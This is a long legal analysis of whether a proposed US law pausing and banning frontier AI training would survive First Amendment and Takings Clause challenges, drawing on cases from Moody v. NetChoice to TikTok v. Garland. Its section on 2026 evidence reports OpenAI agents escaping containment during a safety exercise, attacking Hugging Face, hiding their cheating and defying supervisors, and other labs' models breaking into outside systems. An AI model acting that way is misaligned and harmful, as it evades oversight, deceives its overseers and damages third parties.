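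On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech organization FIRE, which quotes those words on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, thinks she gave the question too little attention.

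*The Listener's First Amendment* notes that Conway's refusal to treat the outputs as speech was tied to the early stage of the lawsuit. She said the company had failed to explain why they were speech, but she did not rule that they are unprotected. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider it. A Georgia state court had meanwhile suggested that outputs could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025).

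Conway drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, label or rank users' posts. Five justices agreed that a platform makes expressive choices of its own, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and arranges other people's posts for its main feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was one of them, but she wrote separately to ask whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves these decisions to an AI system that determines for itself what counts as hateful.

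In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues that language models reflect human choices throughout. Developers select the training text, decide what behavior to reward, and set rules about what the model should refuse. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which then changed the system. Barthold thinks people would not have cared if the pictures had not reflected the company's choices. He would extend First Amendment coverage to any expressive product with a human choice somewhere behind it, however remote, even if the maker could not predict the exact result, as Jackson Pollock could not predict where each drop of paint would land.

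Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that a model's output isn't its developers' speech, because they don't write the rules it follows, which it learns in training, and can't predict what it will answer. They build it to discuss almost anything, including subjects they know nothing about and opinions they reject. Salib compares them to parents, who influence how a child talks without speaking through the child. He argues that the user isn't the speaker either, since people usually ask a model for something they could not have written themselves. Because the model has no constitutional rights, Salib concludes that its output is nobody's protected speech.

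Salib argues against much academic opinion. He reports that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson consider a model's outputs to be its creators' speech in many common cases. Cass Sunstein attributes them to users. Mark and Scher take a view close to Sunstein's. They treat a model as a tool that amplifies its user's speech, like a paintbrush that sometimes does more than the painter intended, and they doubt that courts will give a model its own speech rights.

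Barthold and Salib are persuasive about different outputs. When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to write racist jokes, the refusal expresses company policy about as clearly as a platform's decision to delete such jokes. But it is hard to find anything the company meant to say in the same chatbot's explanation of how to prune a pear tree. Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the study group convened by Brookings that nearly any output can be traced to some human decision, and that courts would find it very difficult to decide when the connection was too weak.

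The argument from readers' rights avoids that problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive foreign communist propaganda in the mail. Corliss Lamont had a right to read *Peking Review* regardless of what rights its editors had. Barthold thinks this right also covers text from a machine. Volokh adds that the Court protects access to the words of dead people, who have no rights to assert. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which filed a brief in *Garcia*, warned that the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration if their output had no protection (EFF, 2025).

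Even Salib accepts that readers have a constitutional interest in AI outputs, though he disagrees about its strength. Courts have sometimes let the government restrict access to unprotected speakers for a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason, which is an easy standard to meet. If judges treated a model as a tool for producing speech, Salib would expect them to apply intermediate scrutiny. Both men would therefore give users some First Amendment argument against a law that dictated a chatbot's answers. A company challenging a halt would have to extend that argument to a training run, which takes place several steps before the model answers a user.

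### From outputs back to the training run

Villasenor considered nearly the same situation in 2023, in Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* He imagined a law against training or using AI models above a certain size and gave the arguments on each side without endorsing either. The government would say that it was regulating computation and that any effect on artists and writers was incidental. Challengers would reply that people use these models largely to make text, images and music, so a cap on computation would in substance restrict expression.

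Villasenor also distinguished writing software from running it. A programmer may express something by writing code for a driverless car, but the car's left turn is not expression. A training run is harder to classify because it consists only of arithmetic but produces a model that generates language.

Challengers could cite cases in which courts refused to separate speech from the process of making it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about California's limits on violent video games, the Supreme Court noted that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. The Ninth Circuit had taken the same approach in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), striking down a ban on tattoo parlors because both tattooing and the finished tattoo were protected expression. A laboratory could add that it lawfully holds the text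 it trains on, and that if the government may not forbid people to read a library and take notes, it may not forbid them to find patterns in the same books with a computer.

Developers could cite *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to argue that limiting the computation used in training limits the quantity of speech. The Court struck down limits on campaign spending because speech on any scale costs money, and it compared a spending limit to letting someone drive anywhere on a single tank of gas. A compute threshold would similarly let a developer choose any training text but limit how much it could use. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, a model with 100 billion weights could be trained on about 17 trillion tokens of text, and one with a trillion weights on only about 1.7 trillion.

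The government would reply that *Buckley* concerned money spent on political messages, while a compute threshold applies regardless of what the text is about. It would also rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Some law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to campus to protest the military's policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened their universities' funding. The schools claimed that excluding recruiters was expressive, but the justices unanimously disagreed, because a person who saw recruiters interviewing off campus could not have known why they were there unless the school explained it. The government would argue that training is similar, because someone walking past a data center could not tell whether the chips inside were training a chatbot, forecasting the weather or mining cryptocurrency.

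The tattoo case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a tattooist decides on each line of the finished tattoo while drawing it, whereas no person considers the individual changes to a model's weights during training. The human choices Barthold describes mostly come before or after the training run. Those choices are real, but a company could make nearly all of them for a model just below the threshold.

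Users would also have a harder case to make than Lamont did. He wanted a magazine issue that was already at the post office, whereas the pause would apparently leave existing chatbots on sale and deprive users only of models that do not exist yet. Barthold would answer with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book he had never read. Booksellers facing that risk would carry only what they had time to inspect, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. A halt could similarly reduce what people eventually get to read, but the books missing from the bookseller's shelves would have existed, while a court would have to guess what an untrained model might have written.

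### Ink, prescriptions and a bookstore

Even if a judge decided that the training computation is not itself speech, restrictions on it could still face First Amendment review, which can apply to laws regulating things that speakers need in order to speak. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used, exempting the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974, only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed anything, and the publisher of the *Minneapolis Star* and the *Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large newspapers. The publisher did not have to prove that the state meant to punish anyone, and an ordinary sales tax might well have cost it more.

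*Sorrell* applied similar reasoning to data. The Court compared Vermont's restriction on drug marketers to a law that kept trade magazines from buying ink. It also gave examples of laws that burden speech only incidentally, such as a ban on outdoor fires, which a city may enforce against someone burning a flag.

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) shows how far the government can go under a general law. A sheriff's deputy investigating an adult bookstore near Buffalo, New York, reported that customers were having sex and soliciting prostitution there. Officials sought to close the building for a year under a public health law. The owners argued that the order would shut down a bookstore. The Court held, 6 to 3, that the First Amendment did not apply, because the law was aimed at prostitution and covered any premises used for it. The majority said judges must still look more closely if expressive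 conduct provoked the penalty, or if a law about something else inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the Minnesota ink tax did.

A threshold of 10^25 operations is worded like the public health law. It applies equally to a model that designs proteins and one that writes essays, and it depends only on how much computation a company performs. Barthold himself accepts that states may regulate an AI company's energy use and cybersecurity, and a computation threshold is closer to a rule about energy use than to one about what chatbots may say.

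In practice the threshold looks more like the ink tax. Most models trained at that scale, perhaps nearly all, generate language, images or computer code. Only a few companies can afford to build them, just as only a few newspapers bought enough ink to owe the tax. But Minnesota taxed ink because newspapers used it, and had no good reason to treat newspapers differently. Congress could say it chose very large training runs because it believes they may produce systems nobody can control. The opinion in *Minneapolis Star* allowed for different treatment based on a special characteristic of the press, and the government would argue that size is the relevant characteristic here.

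The drafting could easily tip the balance.

| How Congress might write the law | Nearest precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operation count for every kind of AI system | *Arcara* | A company crosses the line whatever its model is for |
| The same count, with exemptions for science, medicine and robotics | *Minneapolis Star* | The remaining models mostly write and draw |
| The same count, but only for models used to produce advertising | *Sorrell* | The restriction depends on who wants to speak and about what |
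| A ban on models able to deceive people | *Arcara*'s first exception, arguably | A model deceives mainly through what it communicates |

The last row describes one of the Ban Act's "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The pause would therefore be easier to keep outside the First Amendment than the permanent bans. Challengers to the pause would still search the congressional record for remarks about chatbots and propaganda. In *Arcara*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in a separate opinion that the result would have been different if officials had used the health law as a pretext for closing a store whose books they disliked.

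The Supreme Court did not settle where this boundary lies in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell the app. That law regulated ownership, but it affected a platform where 170 million Americans posted and watched videos. The Court acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for laws that regulate nonexpressive activity but disproportionately burden speakers. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that it did.

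A judge hearing a challenge to the Ban Act could likewise assume that the First Amendment applies without deciding the question. There are good reasons to do so, since it would avoid an opinion on whether machines can speak and make a ruling for the government harder to overturn. The company would still have the weaker argument on coverage if the law limited only the number of computing operations. The TikTok opinion said the number of causal steps between a law and the speech it burdens might matter, and many steps separate a halted training run from a paragraph on a user's screen.

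### Attacking the whole law or part of it

*Moody* also affects what a company should ask the court to do. NetChoice, a trade group, had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law in all its applications. In First Amendment cases, the challenger must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its plainly legitimate ones. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only feeds like Facebook's. Nobody had asked whether the state laws also applied to direct messages, Gmail's filters or Uber, or whether that would be constitutional. The passage about editorial choices was guidance for the lower courts and, as Barthold acknowledges, not strictly necessary to the result.

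A facial challenge to the Ban Act would require the same inventory. The court would need to know how many covered systems write or draw, how many steer vehicles or search for new drugs, and how each rule affects each kind. General-purpose models would be hard to classify, because the same weights can write a poem and break into a computer network. If nearly all the covered systems were chatbots, the ratio might favor the challengers, but they would have to prove it with evidence about an industry that keeps much of its work secret.

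A company could instead challenge the law only as it applied to one planned model. The best plaintiff might be a developer that publishes its model weights, documents how it chose its training text, and intends the model for writers or artists. It could answer Krause's questions with specific evidence and would not have to defend other developers' cyberattack tools. But if it won, the order might protect only its own training run and leave the halt in force for everyone else.

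## Whether a ban could pass the tests for laws that burden speech

The Ban Act could survive even if a court decides that training an AI model is at least partly speech. A judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the pause, because it depends on the number of operations, not on what a model expresses. The separate ban on models able to deceive people would be more likely to get strict scrutiny.

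### A burned draft card

In March 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft registration card in front of a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Congress had made destroying a draft card a crime in 1965. O'Brien later told a jury that he had wanted to win people over to his antiwar beliefs.

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. Under the Court's test, a law that regulates conduct and incidentally limits speech must meet four conditions. Congress must have the power to pass it. The law must further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the limit on speech must be no greater than the interest requires.

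The commerce power probably satisfies the first condition. The second also looks easy to meet because, as Mark and Scher point out, courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. But since *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), courts have also expected the government to show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it. Challengers would argue that a purely American halt would send training abroad and leave today's models on sale. The government could reply that a law may address only part of a problem. When TikTok's lawyers objected that Congress had ignored other threats to Americans' data, the justices rejected the argument.

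On the third condition, O'Brien argued that Congress wanted to silence protesters, but the Court would not strike down an otherwise valid law over Congress's alleged motive. Challengers have a better argument today, because judges now treat a neutral-looking law as content-based if the government adopted it out of disagreement with a message. Sanders, however, has mostly talked about concerns other than disagreement with a message. He asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) whether people want a system that "could act independently of human control".

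A ban could survive a court challenge even if some members of Congress complained about chatbot propaganda during the debate. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the government gave two reasons for forcing a sale: China could collect Americans' data, and it could secretly manipulate what they saw. The second reason arguably concerned content, but the justices upheld the law because they were convinced that Congress would have passed it for the first reason alone.

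The fourth condition would be the hardest to meet. The Court has relaxed it since 1968, so the government no longer has to choose the least restrictive law that would work. It has to show that it would achieve its goal less effectively without the law, and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Laws still fail this softer test. Massachusetts once barred most people from standing within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, and in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) all nine justices voted to strike the law down. The state had not shown that it had seriously tried milder measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. AI companies would cite *McCullen* because Congress has not tried milder measures either. Under the June 2026 order, developers share models with the government before release voluntarily. Ten House members from both parties were still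 asking their leaders in September to speed up the pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Predictions about harm

If the government defended a halt as a way to prevent a catastrophe, it would have to rely on a prediction. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted the government's predictions of future harm and sometimes demanded proof, and the outcome of a challenge to a halt could depend on which approach it followed.

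In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted the government's prediction that China might make ByteDance hand over users' data, without requiring an example of China having done so. TikTok argued that this was unlikely, but the justices gave the government's judgment on national security and foreign policy "substantial respect" and found its prediction a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They also warned that their analysis was narrow and that they had decided the case in a hurry, a week after hearing it.

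*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is even more useful to the government because the law restricted speech more directly. An American human-rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States had designated a terrorist organization, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law. A federal statute made such training a crime. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien* and upheld the statute 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

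Mark and Scher, who favor limits on dangerous AI, think the case supports restricting the release of models, because someone who downloads a capable model also gains resources that can be used for violence. They expect judges to accept this argument more readily for biological weapons than for a model escaping human control, which some courts may find too abstract.

But the *Humanitarian Law Project* majority did not suggest that Congress could also ban such support for domestic organizations, and it stressed that people remained free to speak independently in favor of a terrorist group. TikTok had a foreign parent subject to Chinese law, whereas a halt would mainly restrict American companies because of dangers from their own products.

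In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on studies linking such games to aggression, but Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion found that they showed correlation at best. One of the state's own experts had admitted that the games had about the same effect on children as Bugs Bunny cartoons. California argued that its legislature could make a predictive judgment from competing studies. Scalia answered that such deference applied under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

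The choice of test therefore also determines which side loses if the experts disagree. The government could try to distinguish *Brown* by arguing that researchers had decades to measure the effects of violent games on children who played them, while nobody can run a similar study of extinction. A judge might find that persuasive, but might also worry that it would excuse the government from proving anything as long as the harm it predicted was terrible enough.

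### The evidence in late 2026

The government's strongest evidence would be the July attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged its system had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

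These incidents help justify a halt at the training stage. The OpenAI agents did their damage during a test, so a law that only controlled releases would not have prevented it. Challengers would answer that the labs had failed to secure their test environments, and that Congress could require better isolation, which would burden much less speech than a halt. They would also point out that the attackers caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

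OpenAI's own ratings would help the government connect the incidents to the risk of worse harm. In September the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber abilities. The 2025 version of its safety framework defined that level to include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework also called for safeguards during development, not just before release. If OpenAI sued, the government could use these statements against it in court. OpenAI would presumably answer that it restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and that this shows a company can manage the risk without a halt.

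Developers have also said they might need to slow down. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office has collected statements in which major AI companies indicated they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, went further, telling the sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. These statements make it harder to call the fear irrational, but calling for companies to coordinate or for more oversight is not the same as endorsing a ban with prison terms.

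Challengers could cite respected experts too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on making society more resilient. Both sides could cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Even a 5 percent chance would justify very burdensome precautions, if the estimate is about right. But the estimates are opinions, and the respondents had no past cases to check them against.

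Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could probably win despite this disagreement. In its second *Turner* decision, in 1997, the Court asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if other inferences were possible. The 2026 incidents are substantial evidence that developers can lose control of their models in ways that harm outsiders. They are much weaker evidence that the next generation of models could disempower humanity, so the government would do better to base its case on cyberattacks.

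The president's position could weaken that case. In both TikTok and *Humanitarian Law Project*, judges deferred to Congress and the executive branch, which agreed about the threat. Trump told the United Nations in September that "[w]e will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. If Congress enacted the Ban Act over his veto, the Justice Department might refuse to defend it. House leaders could hire their own lawyers, as they did for the Defense of Marriage Act in 2011. But a judge would have less reason to defer to a security judgment the president rejected, so Congress would need detailed hearings and written findings of its own.

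### Thirty models and one small adjustment

The Ban Act is most vulnerable under intermediate scrutiny where it bars anyone from fine-tuning existing models trained at roughly the scale of GPT-4, above 10^25 operations, during the pause. The research organization Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. There are certainly more now, and many people use them every day.

A newspaper might adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to its house style by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of old articles. At six operations per token for each of the model's 405 billion weights, this would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or about one four-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A single chip could do it in 17 hours at the speed assumed earlier. The fine-tuning would plainly endanger nobody, but it would still modify a covered system.

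The government could fairly reply that fine-tuning can also strip out a model's safeguards, and that much longer additional training can give it new abilities. If Congress exempted all changes to existing models, developers could take a 2025 model and keep training it indefinitely. But Congress could close that loophole by capping the amount of additional training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, for example, generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A separate rule could prohibit removing safeguards. Since such rules are easy to write, a judge could well find that the fine-tuning ban burdens substantially more speech than necessary. The judge might then strike down that ban and leave the rest of the pause in place.

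The threshold for new training runs would be easier to defend, although challengers would ask why it could not be ten times higher. At $2 an hour per chip, and the same chip speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A higher threshold would therefore free many universities and smaller companies from the pause. (On the same assumptions, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million test would begin to apply at about 7 × 10^25.)

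The government could answer that a higher threshold would soon be out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A low threshold leaves a margin for this progress. Under *Turner* and *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), judges give the government some latitude in choosing such a margin and would be reluctant to pick a number themselves.

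| Possible rule | How it changes the burden on speech | What the government could say against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25, including changes to existing models (the Ban Act) | Stops small adjustments to models already in wide use | This is the rule it would have to defend |
| 10^25, with a cap on changes | Lets users adapt existing models | Even small changes can remove safeguards |
| 10^26, with a cap on changes | Also frees universities and smaller companies | More efficient training would make it obsolete within a few years |
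| Suspension of one developer at a time | Stops only work that an official has found dangerous | The official may find out too late |

Suspending one developer at a time would invite retaliation claims like Anthropic's, even though it seems the mildest option. A suspension also probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which was over before OpenAI disclosed its role.

The pause's indefinite length would be another weakness. A judge might accept a one-year halt while a new department writes its rules, but hesitate over one with no end date. Congress could set an expiration date and require new findings to extend it.

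### If strict scrutiny applies

Courts would likely apply strict scrutiny if Congress exempted science and medicine from the pause, or if the case concerned a ban on models that deceive. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the government would still have to prove that the danger is real and that no less restrictive law would deal with it.

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) shows how hard the second part can be to meet. Congress had required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night. Another provision let parents ask for such channels to be blocked at home, but few did. The Court struck down the broader rule, 5 to 4, because the government had not proved that blocking on request would fail if it were well publicized.

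AI companies could propose many milder alternatives to a ban. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require government tests of advanced systems, including attempts to get around their safeguards, and would fine anyone who deployed a system without complying at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The government would have to explain why such tests would not be enough. Its best answer is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and that the Hugging Face attack started in a test. The companies would again propose stricter isolation. The government has no evidence yet that stricter isolation would fail, because no law has required it.

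A few laws do survive strict scrutiny. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the TikTok law assuming this standard applied, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* recounts. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court let Florida bar judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, and said that a law need not be "perfectly tailored". But the TikTok law let the company stay in business by changing owners, while a developer could do nothing to earn permission under the Ban Act's pause. On the evidence available in late 2026, an indefinite pause at 10^25 operations would probably fail strict scrutiny. A short pause for much larger training runs would have a better chance, particularly if Congress had first tried mandatory testing and seen it fail.

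### A law upheld and then ignored

The government won the TikTok case on January 17, 2025, and the law took effect two days later. The next day, Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump never certified this and kept renewing his order for a year. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had incurred no liability by carrying the app. In January 2026 TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its American business, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20 percent.

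The justices had resolved not to "embarrass the future", but Barthold thinks their ruling quickly did. The government also weakened its own emergency argument. It persuaded the Court to decide within a month of taking the case by citing a grave threat, then left that threat in place for a year. Lawyers for an AI company could use this to urge judges to examine the next security forecast more closely.

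A president who opposed the Ban Act could ignore it in the same way, since courts rarely order the executive branch to prosecute anyone. But companies would take a considerable risk by relying on a president's promise not to enforce it. The TikTok law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for weeks until they had Bondi's assurance. Under the Ban Act, executives could go to prison. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so the next administration could charge an executive in 2029 for a training run in 2027. The executive could argue that he had relied on an official assurance, but courts accept that defense only in limited circumstances.

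### Keeping the research secret

A halt on training would leave researchers free to publish better training methods, and each one would let developers train more capable models below the threshold. The government might therefore want to restrict publication as well. Mark and Scher consider a system for classifying AI research. Such a system would face a harder test than the halt, because an order not to publish is a prior restraint.

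The Supreme Court ruled against these orders in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and a state judge shut it down as a public nuisance. The justices sided with Near, 5 to 4, but said the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It lost in the Supreme Court, 6 to 3. Mark and Scher take their test for prior restraints from this case. Under that test, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined. The Court itself said only that the government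 had not met its heavy burden, but later courts have still treated Stewart's wording as a guide.

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, found that the government had met the burden in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). He blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren doubted that readers could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, and that free speech would be of no use to the people killed. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case and the magazine printed the article, so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

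Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and a judge would take an injunction more seriously if a statute authorized it. The Nixon administration had no such statute. The comparison is still weak, because the effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known by 1979, while the worst predictions about AI remain disputed. The government had also controlled most nuclear weapons research from the start, whereas AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades.

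Damage from an AI paper would also rarely be immediate. A reader would need thousands of chips and months of work, just as Morland's readers would have needed plutonium. A court might block a paper that gave step-by-step instructions for making a known model attack power grids, but it would be much less likely to block one on training models with half the usual compute.

Prosecutors have had trouble using even the nuclear secrecy rules. Mark and Scher note that a trial can reveal more of the secret, so officials often respond to leaks with administrative penalties instead. In 2008, the government accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing documents to Israel, including restricted nuclear data, but charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

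Scientists can keep research secret without a law requiring it. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and the First Amendment does not prevent them from agreeing to withhold more.

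### Approval before release

The Ban Act raises the prior-restraint problem more directly after the pause ends, when developers need approval to deploy an advanced model. If a model's weights or outputs are speech, the Act then requires developers to get a license before they speak.

The basic rules for such licenses come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court threw out his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to start the lawsuit himself and could wait months for a ruling. It held that a censor must promptly either issue the license or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint in the meantime must be brief.

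The Ban Act's approval process would be hard to run on those terms. Tests of an advanced model can take months, and the department would want the power to reject a model without first persuading a judge. A law written to satisfy *Freedman* might give the department 60 days to approve a model or sue to block it, and let the developer go ahead if the department did neither. Sponsors who fear superintelligence would be unlikely to want a law that allowed its release because the department missed a deadline.

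An AI approval system may not have to follow *Freedman*'s procedures. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without those procedures, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city only needed clear standards and a way for applicants to go to court. Mark and Scher think an AI approval system could qualify for the same treatment if it tested for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power. A test of whether a model breaks out of a sealed network would qualify. A test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen is harder to separate from content, and a department that refused approval on that ground would probably have to meet *Freedman*'s deadlines.

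## Whether the government would have to pay

A company that failed to block a halt could still demand payment for what it lost. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". The government must therefore pay when it seizes property, and sometimes when it regulates property so severely that the effect is much the same.

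The clause allows a taking if the government pays. A company with a large claim against the federal government sues in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury what it gets. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that judges have no reason to block a taking when the owner can sue for payment afterward. A valid claim would therefore make the Ban Act more expensive but leave it in force. If Congress barred such claims, however, a judge might block the seizure.

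Companies would have to choose the order of their lawsuits carefully, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim if the same company already has another suit pending over substantially the same facts. A laboratory that first went to an ordinary federal court to block the halt might have to finish that case before seeking compensation. It would have six years to file that second claim.

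A company might even recover money for an illegal halt. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), landlords sought payment for the pandemic eviction ban that the Supreme Court had ended in 2021. The government argued that it owed nothing for an order Congress had never authorized. A divided panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, let the landlords' suit proceed because health officials had been trying in good faith to carry out a statute. So if a president stopped training under a weak reading of an old law, a court could strike down the order and the government could still face claims for the weeks it lasted. The companies would first have to show that stopping their work was a taking.

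### Seizing property and restricting its use

The government's duty to pay is clearest when it takes possession of something. To keep raisin prices up, the Agriculture Department ran a program that required California growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent of it in one year. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused, the department fined them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight justices agreed that the program took the growers' property and that the rule for seizing land applies equally to movable property. Chips and the drives that store model weights are movable property.

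*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule to temporary entry. California required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Court held, 6 to 3, that this was a taking. The majority made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a license, so the Ban Act's inspectors could probably enter a data center without the government owing compensation.

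Owners are much less likely to be paid when the government only restricts what they do with their property. One of the more successful owners was David Lucas, who paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina before the state banned building on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all of a property's economic value is a taking, unless the owner never had the right to use the property that way, for example because the use would be a nuisance. The majority added that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules on trade might make those goods worthless.

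If some value remains, judges apply the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much the regulation costs the owner, how far it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action. The government is more likely to have to pay if the rule resembles a seizure than if it spreads burdens across an industry. In *Penn Central*, the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower over the station, and the owner lost its claim. The Court considered the property as a whole, and the station was still earning money.

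Judges use the same balance for temporary bans. Landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners worked out how to protect the lake, and argued they had lost all use of their land for that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused, 6 to 3, to treat the moratorium as an automatic taking, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism. The Ban Act's pause has no end date and could easily last longer than a year.

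### Breweries, eagle feathers and gold mines

Governments have shut down industries before, mostly without compensating the owners. When Kansas banned brewing, the value of Peter Mugler's brewery in Salina fell from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way the legislature considered harmful. The Court reached the same result in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), where a Los Angeles brickmaker's land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

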